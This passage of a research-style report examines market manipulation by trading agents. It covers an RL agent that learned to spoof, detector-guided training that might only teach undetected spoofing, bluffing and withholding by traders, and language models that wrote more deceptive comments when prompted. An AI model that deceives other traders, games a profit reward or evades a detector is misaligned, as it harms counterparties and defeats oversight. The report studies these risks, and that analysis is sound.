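With 2,500-share bids, the ten book readers together lost about $7.0 million a day, and the agent received less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the random and value traders who took the other side of the book readers' bad trades. Bids of 1,250 shares had earned the agent about twice as much and cost the book readers about a third less, so an agent's profit from spoofing is a poor measure of the damage it does.

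### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to change what the agent learned. The first, reward shaping, multiplied the reward from a profitable sale by one minus the detector's output:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where r is the original reward and Θ is the output for the last 20 actions. If Θ was 0.9, a $1,000 profit counted as only $100.

The second method, action reranking, changed how the agent chose actions without changing its reward. The agent normally picked actions at random, favouring those with higher Q values. Before each choice, Byrd's program added each possible action to the recent history, ran the detector on the result and multiplied the action's Q value by 1 − Θ. This usually made an action less likely if it would complete a suspicious sequence.

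| Agent | Average daily profit | Detector output | Average daily loss of a book reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

The last column leaves out the book reader with the fastest connection, whose results Byrd reported separately. All four rows use the same market, and the three unrestricted agents could take the same actions.

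Both methods cut the detector's output by at least 90%, and the agent kept about a third of its profit. They also removed the unrestricted agent's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to other traders accidentally filling its false bids. Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned a high profit without learning to spoof.

That conclusion depends on the detector, because Byrd defines spoofing as behaviour with a high detector output. An agent trained to lower this output might stop spoofing or learn a version the detector misses, and the score would improve either way. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit what the detector recognises.

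The book readers' losses are a reason for doubt, because they still lost almost 50 times as much with the guided agents as with the restricted one. They may have reacted badly to genuine bids, or the agents may still have been misleading them, but less often or less recognisably. A second detector, trained on different examples and not used to train the agents, would have helped to separate these explanations.

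The formulas also have weaknesses. At a detector output of 0.755, reward shaping leaves 24.5% of the profit. That would be about $15,100 of the unrestricted agent's $61,764, or 37 times what the restricted agent earned. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, because the detector output at the moment of a sale may have been higher than the average. But a penalty that takes a fixed share of the profit leaves the agent with more money as spoofing becomes more lucrative. Reranking can make a suspicious action look better than before if its Q value is negative, since multiplying −10 by 0.1 gives −1.

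One possible improvement is to keep training the detector as the agent adapts. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes another simulation, in which a model learned to disguise spoofing as market making (offering to both buy and sell). When the researchers trained a detector against it, the model eventually had to make markets without spoofing to avoid detection.

Byrd's numbers are not reliable forecasts for real markets. The agent's six possible actions already included the parts of a spoofing strategy, and Byrd set the size of the bids. The agent's connection to the exchange was also hundreds of times faster than any book reader's. Most importantly, the book readers never learned from their losses, whereas a real firm that lost $750,000 a day to the same trick would change its program or stop trading.

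### Intent in US spoofing law

US commodities law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders may legally cancel orders for many reasons, such as new information, so the same sequence of orders can be legal or illegal depending on whether the trader already planned to cancel when placing them.

Intent is hard to establish for a learned policy. Byrd's agent had a table of numbers and no plan in the ordinary sense, and its developer might have wanted only profit. Guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) says that reckless conduct is not a spoofing violation. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a trading agent may not currently break this rule, though other rules against fraud or manipulation might still apply. A developer who had seen the order records and kept the agent running would presumably find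 it harder to claim that the spoofing was accidental.

A language model further complicates the question of intent because it may write down a plan to cancel an order before placing it. Investigators could use the plan as evidence of what the system was doing, but courts would still have to decide whose intent it represents. Another model could place exactly the same orders without writing anything down.

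Intent is also difficult to use in training. A reward formula can use orders, cancellations and prices as inputs, but not a legal finding about someone's state of mind. Byrd's detector identifies a pattern of actions rather than intent, so it could flag an innocent trader or miss a guilty one.

People who spoof risk large penalties. The CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one that ended in a record $920 million settlement.

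### Why false prices might disappear quickly

Prediction markets may still be trustworthy despite price pushing, because anyone who recognises a false price can profit by correcting it. In the LMSR example, the traders who moved the price back towards 0.5 earned the $20.3 that the pusher lost. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea took this argument further in a 2009 paper, *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, the money a manipulator stands to lose gives other traders a reason to gather better information, so prices can become more accurate on average.

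Experiments give some support to this view. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter as evidence that even small markets can resist manipulation. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate US election betting in the early 20th century and placed 15 bets of their own in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. They found that prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels.

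Colin Camerer's 1998 racetrack experiment was also reassuring. He placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, which resembles spoofing more than price pushing. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives several reasons why this evidence is inconclusive. Historical studies cannot show what the price would have done without the manipulation. Laboratory markets usually involve students trading on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, and researchers can run only a few of them. Rhode and Strumpf studied only two election markets, too few to detect a small but lasting effect. Racetrack bettors learn the result within minutes and have seen many similar races, so they may agree more closely about the right odds.

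### The effects of 817 small pushes

Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a prediction market with about 10,000 active users at the time. Users traded in a currency called mana, which they could not exchange for dollars but could donate to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. Manifold's prices were well calibrated despite the weak financial incentive, so events priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

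The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They then compared the average prices of the two groups where they had traded.

| Time after the push | Gap between the two groups | Share of the original gap that had disappeared |
|---|---:|---:|
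| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The effect after 60 days is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.9 to 8.2 points. Among the 771 markets still open then, the gap was 5.9 points. The evidence for downward pushes alone is weaker. By day 60, the markets pushed down no longer differed significantly from the untouched group in the full sample, but they did among the markets still open.

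Some markets corrected the push much more than others. The next table gives the share of the gap that disappeared within a week.

| Characteristic | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
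| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Metaculus is a forecasting site that gives traders a second probability to compare with the price. The pattern makes sense, but only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so prices on popular questions may have recovered for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap disappeared in a week.

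Why would traders leave money on the table? Rasooly and Rozzi's model gives two reasons. Traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they may correct only part of an error. They may also take the false price as information. In the model, a trader who starts with a belief π and sees a price p adopts the new belief

π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ measures how much the trader learns from the price. If λ is 0.4, a push from 50 to 55 cents raises the belief of someone who started at 50% to 52%. If λ is 1, everyone accepts the new price and nobody corrects it.

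In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi used 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Some of the effect faded, but on each of the next six days the average price remained higher in markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. The sample was too small to establish whether prices corrected faster when real money was involved.

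The main experiment excluded any market in which a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, and the average market had only 27 traders at the time of the bet. The results are therefore strong evidence about small markets but much weaker evidence about large ones, such as a presidential election market with millions of dollars in it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push might last even longer in a large market because it would cost more to undo, but nobody has tested this at scale.

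Prices also became only modestly less accurate. If the original prices were right, the average error of 3.75 points that remained after a week would worsen the expected Brier score by its square, about 0.0014. That is small compared with the Brier score of 0.151 for Polymarket prices on the questions in Turtel's study. A 30-point error would add 0.09, but traders might correct such an obvious error much faster.

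### Rich traders and thin political markets

Smart and colleagues simulated an election market to study larger distortions. The market had 100 well-informed bettors and a "whale", a trader who had far more money and always valued the contract too highly. In the version without herding, the whale needed about 40% of the market's money to cause what the researchers considered a meaningful error.

A short derivation shows where the error comes from. Suppose that the right price is η, the whale's valuation is W, and the whale holds a share ρ of the money. If each side trades in proportion to its money and to its distance from the market price m, the price settles where

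(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0,

which gives

m − η = ρ(W − η).

A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high moves the price by 4 points, while one with 30% of the money and a valuation 30 points too high moves it by 9. The formula has no threshold, so the 40% figure depends on the simulation's settings and on how large an error one considers meaningful.

The error lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly. Moderate herding, in which bettors gave some weight to the market price when forming their beliefs, made little difference, but very strong herding delayed the recovery and made the price oscillate. Well-informed bettors earned more when the whale was present, as expected from Hanson and Oprea's argument.

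However, the whale was wrong or stubborn. It did not plan around its own effect on the price or try to sell to traders who followed it. The simulation therefore tests how far a trader with a lot of money can distort a price, but not whether a profit-seeking agent would try to.

Real cases are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A large price movement caused by one trader isn't proof of manipulation. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised his odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so the purchases may have added information.

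A case from California's 2026 election for governor looks more suspicious. According to an August 2026 report in the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews, one Polymarket user spent more than $44,000 on contracts for Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José. The market price rose to imply a 96% chance that he would win, while he was polling at about 4%. A candidate with so little support is very unlikely to have a 96% chance of winning. Other traders bet against Mahan and the price gradually fell, but some news outlets had already presented the surge as a sign of strong support. The buyer's motive is unknown.

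The same report describes a CNN segment that cited a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House with only $16,000 in total trades. Order books for markets of similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars could move the odds by 10 points. This is only one newspaper's account, but the amounts are plausible given what Rasooly and Rozzi paid to push prices.

People can also try to move a price with false information instead of money. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest testing whether misleading comments would work. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, August 2026) reports on a fake-poll stunt that may not have been aimed at the markets. The report came amid growing concern about attempts to influence prediction markets before the US midterm elections.

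### Which pushes a profit reward would teach

Someone may find it worthwhile to push a price even at a loss. Politicians have bet on themselves to look more popular, and a campaign might accept a $20,000 loss in return for favourable news coverage. An agent rewarded for profit gets no credit for that coverage, only the loss, so training should discourage this kind of price pushing.

The Manifold experiment is therefore more worrying for people who rely on prices than for developers who train agents on profit. An agent that pushed a price from 50 to 55 cents would have paid about 52.5 cents per contract. After a week, the average correction would have brought the price down to about 53.75 cents. Selling the same contracts would have pushed it down by about another 5 cents, for an average sale price of 51.25 cents. The agent would have lost more than a cent per contract, even though most of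 the distortion remained when it started selling.

An agent could still learn to push prices in markets where enough traders follow. It would have to recognise those markets and sell before the correction, which is harder than moving a price. Whether it learns to do this depends heavily on the traders it meets in training. The agent will learn that pushing works if they always follow price rises, as simple simulated traders may, but it will lose money and learn to avoid pushing if they are skilled at spotting false prices. An agent trained in a simulation can therefore learn a strategy that fails in the real market, or miss one that would succeed there.

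An agent can also be rewarded for pushing a price in one market because it holds a position in another. If traders in a large market copy the price of a smaller one, an agent might lose $22 pushing the small market and gain $50 on contracts it already owns in the large one. A reward based on the profit of the whole account would count this as a $28 success. Even if no other traders copied the price, an agent could profit by pushing it at the moment it determines a contract's final value. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the total profit would not see that the agent had gained it by making a price less accurate.

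## Bluffing and withholding information

A price pusher can make money without knowing anything about the event. A trader who does know something can also bluff by trading against her own information to mislead others, then profit later from their mistakes. Or she can withhold her information until the others have traded on theirs. Both strategies require a trader who returns to the market. Unlike spoofing, both also work against an automated market maker.

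### An example with two coins

Traders A and B each see one coin that the other cannot. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and both traders know this. A contract pays $1 if the coins match. It trades in an LMSR market with b = 1 and opens at 0.5. A trades first, then B, then A again, and then the market closes. Neither trader moves the price below 0.01 or above 0.99, because a trader who moved it to 0 or 1 and was wrong would face an unlimited loss.

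Suppose A sees heads. The coins match if B's coin is also heads, so she believes 0.6. If she trades honestly, she moves the price to 0.6 and expects to earn

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020.

If A's coin had been tails, she would have moved the price to 0.4, so B can infer her coin from the price. Now that he knows both coins, he moves the price to 0.99 if they match and to 0.01 if they don't, which leaves A nothing more to earn.

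Now suppose A sees heads but moves the price to 0.4. This trade loses 0.061 on average. If B trusts it, he concludes that her coin is tails, so he moves the price to 0.01 if his own coin is heads and to 0.99 if it is tails. He is wrong in either case. A can tell from his trade whether his coin is heads or tails, so she moves the price to the opposite extreme and earns ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595.

A can also leave the price at 0.5. B then has only his own coin to go on, so he moves the price to 0.6 or 0.4. A works out B's coin from that move and moves the price to the correct extreme, earning ln(0.99/0.6) = 0.501 whichever coin B has.

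The table shows the average results when A sees heads.

| A's first move | A's first trade | A's second trade | A's total | B's total | Cost to sponsor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest, to 0.6 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| None | 0 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.182 | 0.683 |
| Bluff, to 0.4 | −0.061 | 4.595 | 4.534 | −3.851 | 0.683 |

The sponsor pays the same amount each time because the closing price is equally accurate. B pays for most of the bluff. The exact amount depends on how far B moves the price when it trusts A. If nobody moved the price below 0.05 or above 0.95, A's correction would earn 2.94 instead of 4.595.

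A sponsor who looked only at the closing price would see nothing wrong. But between B's trade and A's correction, the price would be 1% for an event that was certain, or 99% for one that was impossible. If the market closed before A corrected the price, the error would be permanent. A's private forecast is correct throughout, so the bluff makes only the public price wrong.

Rahul Sami, who helped work out the theory, says in the University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* that bluffing "defeats the purpose" of a prediction market. For the same reason, an agent that bluffs to earn a profit reward is reward hacking.

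### Why B stops trusting the price

B loses 3.851 only if he takes A's price at face value. If A always bluffed, he could infer the opposite of what her price implies. If he thinks she bluffs sometimes, he will give her price less weight. For example, if he thinks it has a 75% chance of being honest, he stops at 0.25 or 0.75, and A earns 1.38 instead of 4.595 by correcting the price. But B has to be just as suspicious of an honest price, so when A is honest and the coins match, he moves the price only to 0.75, although the correct price is close to 1.

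Chen and colleagues calculate how often A would bluff in a similar game, in which the contract pays only if both coins are heads. They let A choose between trading honestly and trading as if she had heads. With fair coins, the game is in equilibrium when A bluffs a third of the times she sees tails, meaning that neither trader can gain by changing strategy alone. If B has heads and A appears to have heads too, he moves the price to 0.75 instead of 1. Bluffing costs A 0.69 compared with honesty and earns her 1.39 later half the time, so on average she gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

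### When honesty is the best strategy

Whether bluffing can be profitable depends on how traders' private information is related. Chen and colleagues prove two contrasting results about the LMSR. Both results assume that traders are indifferent to risk, know how everyone's information is related, and draw the right conclusions from prices.

In the first case, the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. Suppose customers bet on whether a manufacturer used poor materials in a batch of products. If it did, 10% of the products break in the first month, and otherwise 1% do. Each customer knows whether their own product broke. One product breaking is evidence that others will break too, but it doesn't help someone who already knows which materials were used to predict other breakages.

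In the second case, the signals are independent outright. In an election, each voter knows their own vote, which arguably tells them nothing about anybody else's, and the votes together decide the result. The two coins are another example. If each signal always affects the right answer and anyone trades more than once, honest trading is not an equilibrium, because somebody could gain by bluffing if everybody else were honest.

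The customers have overlapping information. Suppose good and poor materials were equally likely at first, and b = 1. The first customer with a broken product moves the price from 0.5 to 0.909 and expects to earn 0.39. A second customer with a broken product can only move it to 0.990 and expects to earn 0.06. A customer who waits therefore risks earning less, because someone else may trade on nearly the same information first.

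The coins, by contrast, are worth little separately and a lot together. Knowing one coin earns an honest first trader 0.020, while knowing both is worth 0.683. Economists call such signals complements, as opposed to substitutes, which are signals that overlap.

The proof that bluffing pays with independent signals is short. Let a be what A saw, ã what she pretends to have seen and b what B saw. If B trusts her, bluffing instead of trading honestly changes her expected profit by

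Σ P(b) D(p(a,b)‖p(ã,b)) − D(p(a)‖p(ã)),

where the sum runs over B's possible signals, p(a,b) is the correct forecast given both signals, and p(a) is the forecast given A's signal alone. The first term is what A earns by correcting B, and the second is what the false price costs her compared with an honest one. Since B's signal is independent of hers, p(a) is just the average of p(a,b) over B's signals, and p(ã) is the average of p(ã,b). Averaging two sets of forecasts in the same way cannot increase the relative entropy between them, so the correction earns at least as much as the bluff costs. With the coins, the gain is 4.595 − 0.081 = 4.514. The averaging step fails for the customers, because a customer's own experience changes what they should expect of the others.

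Real markets often fall between the two cases. Two polling firms that sample the same voters have overlapping information, as the customers do. Two insiders who each know one company's secret bid for a contract are closer to the coin holders. An agent trained on thousands of markets will probably encounter both kinds.

### Waiting for everyone else

*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) shows what traders with independent signals do in equilibrium instead of being honest, for markets with a fixed number of trades in a known order. Under some technical conditions, a trader whose last turn comes after another trader's last turn reveals nothing until that other trader has finished. If the order is A, B, A, for example, B learns nothing from A's first trade.

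A does better here by staying silent than by bluffing, because B understands her strategy. He can learn something from any price that depends on her information, even if she sometimes lies. The total profit available to the two traders is fixed, so A earns most when B earns least, which happens when he learns nothing from her.

Every trader is honest at their last turn, because they have no later trade to protect, so the closing price combines all the information. In the worst equilibrium, though, everyone waits until their last turn to reveal what they know. A company that opens a market in January about a June launch might learn almost nothing until shortly before the market closes, which could be too late to act.

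Gao and colleagues also examined signals that are dependent both before and after the outcome is known. In any equilibrium of a restricted game with three trades, A trades honestly, stays silent or mixes honesty with a misleading price. The paper gives an example in which honesty is an equilibrium. It also cites a 2010 laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, in which participants behaved as Chen's theory predicts when everybody knew the trading order in advance. This is some evidence that people respond to these incentives, at least in simple markets.

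### A subsidy that shrinks over time

Chen and colleagues propose a discounted LMSR, which multiplies the gain or loss on the i-th trade by δ^(i−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the second trade counts for 90% of its normal value and the third for 81%. This reduces what A can earn by trading again after B.

In the coin example, A's second trade is the third in the market, so she earns 0.501δ² by staying silent. She earns more by being honest only if δ is below 0.20, meaning each trade counts for less than a fifth as much as the one before. If B trusts her, honesty is more profitable than bluffing only if δ is below 0.13.

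Chen and colleagues do not prove that a milder discount makes everyone honest, and some bluffing may remain in equilibrium. What they prove is that the price eventually becomes accurate. Their result covers two traders with independent signals who take turns indefinitely, with the discount applied after each pair of trades. Let Dₙ be the average relative entropy between the price after n trades and the price that both signals together would justify. In every equilibrium,

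Dₙ ≤ D₀ δ^(cn), where c = −ln(1 + C)/(4 ln C).

C measures how useful the signals are separately. It is the sum of what each trader could earn from their own signal alone, divided by what the two signals are worth together. The formula uses the lowest value this ratio reaches during the game, which must be above 0 for the bound to work. Without the discount, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

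The theorem's guarantee can be weak. If C is 0.5, the upper limit on the error halves about every 45 trades when δ is 0.9, and about every 7 when δ is 0.5. The coins start with a C of only about 0.06, so with δ = 0.9 the limit would take at least 1,400 trades to halve. The actual error might fall much faster than the guaranteed rate.

A steep discount also makes the market worse at gathering information. With δ = 0.2, B's honest trade in the coin example earns 0.13 instead of 0.66, even though his coin settles the question. In the model, traders have all their information at the start, but in real markets news arrives throughout. A developer who learned about a serious bug in May would have little reason to trade on it if the subsidy had nearly disappeared by April.

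The discount also applies to losses, so it makes late manipulation cheaper. In the earlier market with b = 100, pushing the price from a correct 0.5 to 0.8 cost $22.3 on average. If each trade counts for 90% of the one before, the same push costs only $2.7 as the 21st trade. Other traders would also earn less by correcting it. The discount does not raise the sponsor's maximum loss.

Discounting looks more promising in later work. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes a discounted scoring rule that makes reporting honestly and promptly the best strategy in almost all prediction settings. Another option is to pay traders more. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, show that ordinary scoring-rule markets guarantee honesty only under restrictive conditions, including a fixed trading order and one trade per person. They design markets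 that work without these conditions but increase the sponsor's maximum loss, and they prove that no smaller increase would be enough.

### Which contracts reveal the information anyway

For some contracts, bluffing may delay an accurate price but not prevent it. Michael Ostrovsky identified these contracts in a 2012 paper, *Information aggregation in dynamic markets with strategic traders*. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) explains the result and uses it to design an experiment.

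Ostrovsky's condition is called separability. A contract fails it if, for some set of starting beliefs, every trader's private information leads them to agree with the price while the contract's value is still uncertain, so the market can get stuck. If a contract is separable, then in any equilibrium of a market with unlimited trading rounds, the price approaches the contract's true value. This holds for any starting price, whether or not traders care about later profits. The result doesn't establish how long this takes, and Gao and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had proved that such an equilibrium always exists.

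The contract on matching coins is not separable. With fair coins, a trader who sees one coin puts the chance of a match at 0.5, whether it shows heads or tails. If the price is 0.5, neither trader has any reason to trade, although together they know whether the coins match. A contract that pays only if both coins are heads doesn't have this problem, because anyone who sees tails knows it is worthless.

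Ostrovsky also gives a test that resembles a vote. A Yes/No contract passes if, for any price between 0 and 1, each trader's possible signals can be assigned numbers so that the numbers for the signals received add up to more than zero whenever the contract pays and less than zero whenever it doesn't. A contract that pays if at least two of three signals are Yes passes, with +1 for each Yes and −1 for each No. The matching contract fails because the totals for heads-heads and tails-tails would both have to be positive, and those for heads-tails and tails-heads both negative. Each pair of totals adds up the same four numbers, so both pairs have the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

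A sponsor can therefore get better information by changing the question. For example, instead of one contract on whether two departments will both succeed or both fail, a company could offer a separate contract on each combination of results. Each contract would pay in only one case, and such contracts are always separable.

### Language models with private information

Galanis used only separable contracts, so fully rational traders should have found the right price in every market. Three language models traded in turn under the LMSR, for three, six or nine rounds in total. The contract was a bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target, which depended on three independent Yes/No signals, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million. The models knew how the signals determined the answer, and together they always had enough information to work it out.

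The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the January markets, the table gives the median probability of the right answer implied by the closing price. The last two columns give the share of markets that closed within 0.1 of the contract's true value.

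| Level and condition for payment | Median probability, January | Within 0.1, four strongest January teams | Within 0.1, April teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy: at least two signals are Yes | Near 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium: all three are Yes, but one is No | Near 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard: all three are Yes, and they are | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest: exactly two are Yes, but all three are | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

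Each model saw one signal in the first three levels and two in the hardest, where it also had to reason about why another trader had not moved the price. All three signals were Yes, so each model saw two Yes signals and did not know the third. Honest traders would set the price to 0.5 in the first round and leave it there in the second. The third trader should then realise that if the signal she could not see had been No, the second trader would have known that the contract paid and moved the price to 1. Since he didn't, all three signals must be Yes and the contract is worthless.

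The April models did better at the first three levels but no better at the hardest. They were confidently wrong in 10.4% of the hardest markets, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, but 66.0% of their markets closed near 0.5. A price near 0.5 is less misleading than a confident error, but an outsider can't learn the answer from it. These models are now several releases old, so current ones may do better.

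Galanis told some models to maximise their profit in the current round only, and others to maximise it over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect other traders' beliefs. The choice of instruction had no detectable effect on the accuracy of closing prices. This doesn't settle whether the models traded strategically, because Ostrovsky's theorem predicts accurate prices even when traders are skilled strategists. Galanis therefore looked for signs of strategy in what the models wrote. Each model gave a private justification for its trade, which it could read in later rounds, and in some markets it could also post a public comment.

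Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public comments averaged 40, and the private messages were longer on average in 99% of the markets with comments. Galanis calls this information hoarding, but the word count is weak evidence of concealment because a short comment can be honest. As a more direct measure, Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each comment revealed the model's signal, withheld it or lied about it. By that measure, the models' comments were most guarded in the first round and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

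The timing doesn't fit a plan to withhold information until it no longer has any value. In a nine-round market, the model that trades in round 6 trades again in round 9, so under such a plan it would still hide its signal in round 6. The first and second models make their last trades in rounds 7 and 8, when honesty costs them nothing, yet they did not become noticeably more open then. The models seem to have responded either to the rounds that the prompt mentioned as possible endings or to the third trader's position, since it always trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Neither explanation involves planning deception across rounds.

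In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the models about the first wave's results, including that public comments had not affected accuracy. The comments became more deceptive, but the accuracy of prices did not change. Information in the prompt can therefore make models less honest, even without any training on profit.

These measures cover comments, but a bluff in the coin example is a trade. At the two easier levels, prices in the strongest teams' markets closely followed the path that honest trading would produce, which suggests that those models rarely bluffed with their trades. At the harder levels, a false price could result from either a bluff or a mistake.

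### What training on profit could change

Galanis did not train the models on their profits, so their failure to plan is weak evidence about what they would learn from a profit reward. An agent can also learn a strategy from its rewards without planning it, as Byrd's spoofing agent did.

Withholding may be especially easy to learn. When A sees heads in the coin example, honest trading earns her 0.182 if the coins match and loses her 0.223 if they don't. She would need about 100 such trades for her expected total profit to equal its standard deviation. If she stays silent, she later earns 0.501 every time. The reward for silence is therefore larger and less noisy, provided that training credits the later profit to the decision to wait. A myopic agent would get nothing for waiting and would still learn to trade honestly.

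Bluffing, like price pushing, depends more than withholding does on the opponents an agent meets in training. In the coin example, bluffing earns over 200 times as much as honesty against traders who always trust the price. When opponents learn to discount the price, bluffing becomes less profitable, but agents still have an incentive to wait. In a market full of such agents, all might hold back their information, even without colluding.

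Withholding would also be hard to detect. Byrd's detector looked for suspicious sequences of orders, but an agent that waits places no orders until its last trade, which is honest. Its operator would see a good profit and an accurate closing price. To notice the problem, the operator would have to compare earlier prices with what the agent knew at the time, for example by asking it for a forecast before each round and recording the answers.

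## Collecting subsidies without adding information

A trader who bluffs or waits is hiding information, but an agent can also earn money in a subsidised market without having any. Sponsors want information but cannot observe it directly, so they pay for something that usually accompanies it. The LMSR pays for moving the price towards the outcome, and some exchanges also pay for activity, such as trading volume or standing offers to buy and sell. An agent that can cheaply produce the movement or the activity collects the payment even if it adds no information.

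### Racing on public news

Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 still quotes 0.5 for an on-time launch when the company makes an announcement that makes 0.95 the obvious probability. The first trader to move the price expects to earn

100 [0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5)] = $49.5.

That is 71% of the sponsor's maximum loss of $69.3, paid for information that everyone has a moment later. The second reader finds the price already at 0.95 and earns nothing.

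The payment depends on how far a trader moves the price, not on how hard the information was to find. Suppose a researcher works out a week before the announcement that the right probability is 0.7. She moves the price there and expects to earn $8.2. The announcement will then move the probability to either 0.95 or 0.05, and whoever reads it first expects to earn $41.2. The two expected payments add up to the same $49.5, and the researcher gets a sixth of it. If her research costs $10, she won't do it, and the first reader will collect the whole amount.

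Training on profit would also teach racing much faster than research. The news reader needs about two independent trades like this one for its expected total profit to equal the standard deviation of that total, while the researcher needs about 22.

The race has some value, because people who rely on the market are better off if the price reflects the news within seconds instead of hours. But when ten programs are watching the same announcement, the winner may have corrected the price less than a second sooner than another program would have. A bigger subsidy only increases the winner's profit. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) models an LMSR whose liquidity provider loses money to informed traders who buy before the price reflects what they have observed, and this loss grows in proportion to the market's depth.

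In an order book, the fastest traders profit at the expense of traders whose standing offers are out of date. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how firms in stock markets have to pay for speed to avoid trading at outdated prices, and how investors bear the cost through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Researchers pay that wider gap too when they trade, so racing to trade on outdated offers can discourage research even where nobody pays a subsidy.

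### The same question in several markets

If sponsors list the same question in several subsidised markets, they pay for the same information in each one. A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to earn $19.3 in one logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market that opens at 0.5, and about $96 across five such markets. The sponsors' maximum loss rises from $69.3 with one market to $347 with five.

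One market with b = 500 would pay her the same amount, so the duplicates don't necessarily waste money. But if she trades in one market first, an agent can copy her price into the other four and collect $77 of that money without knowing anything about the launch. Each small market is also cheaper to manipulate than one large market.

Duplicates are often hard to spot. "Before July" and "in the first half of the year" mean the same thing, while two contracts with identical titles may settle under different rules. Duplicates also affect training data, since an agent that learns one fact may receive a reward for every question it can answer with that fact.

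### Arbitrage between linked contracts

Arbitrage means profiting from prices that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and contracts on them cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. An agent that knows nothing about the candidates can buy one of each for 95 cents and receive $1 whoever wins.

The agent's purchases still improve the prices slightly. If they raise all n prices equally until the total reaches $1, the sum of the squared errors falls by g²/n, where g is the original gap between the total and $1. Here that is 0.05²/3, or about 0.0008, whatever the right probabilities are. But the agent has no information about which price was wrong. If only the first candidate's price was too low, the purchases correct a third of that error and make the other two prices slightly too high.

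A 5-cent profit from arbitrage is a much clearer training signal than a 5-cent profit from forecasting. The underpriced 60-cent contract discussed earlier also earns 5 cents on average, but an agent needs hundreds of such bets before its profit can be distinguished from luck. Arbitrage carries little risk beyond the chance that one of the orders fails, so an agent could learn it from a handful of trades.

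*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders earned $39.6 million this way on Polymarket, in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Source of the profit | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| Yes and No prices of the same contract | $10.6 million |
| Contracts within one market, exactly one of which pays | $29.0 million |
| Separate markets linked by logic | $0.095 million |

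The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten made about a fifth of the total. Saguillo and colleagues describe the biggest players' behaviour as bot-like. The figure for linked markets is low partly because the search found only 13 suitable pairs, all about the 2024 US election.

The true total is probably much lower. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter criteria to the same period and found only $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues had combined purchases made up to 950 blockchain blocks, or about half an hour, apart. A trader who buys Yes at 40 cents, sees the price rise and then buys No at 50 cents has locked in a profit, but she risked a loss before the second purchase. Gebele and colleagues counted only purchases made within about ten seconds of a conversion between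 linked contracts, or complete sets of contracts assembled within ten minutes.
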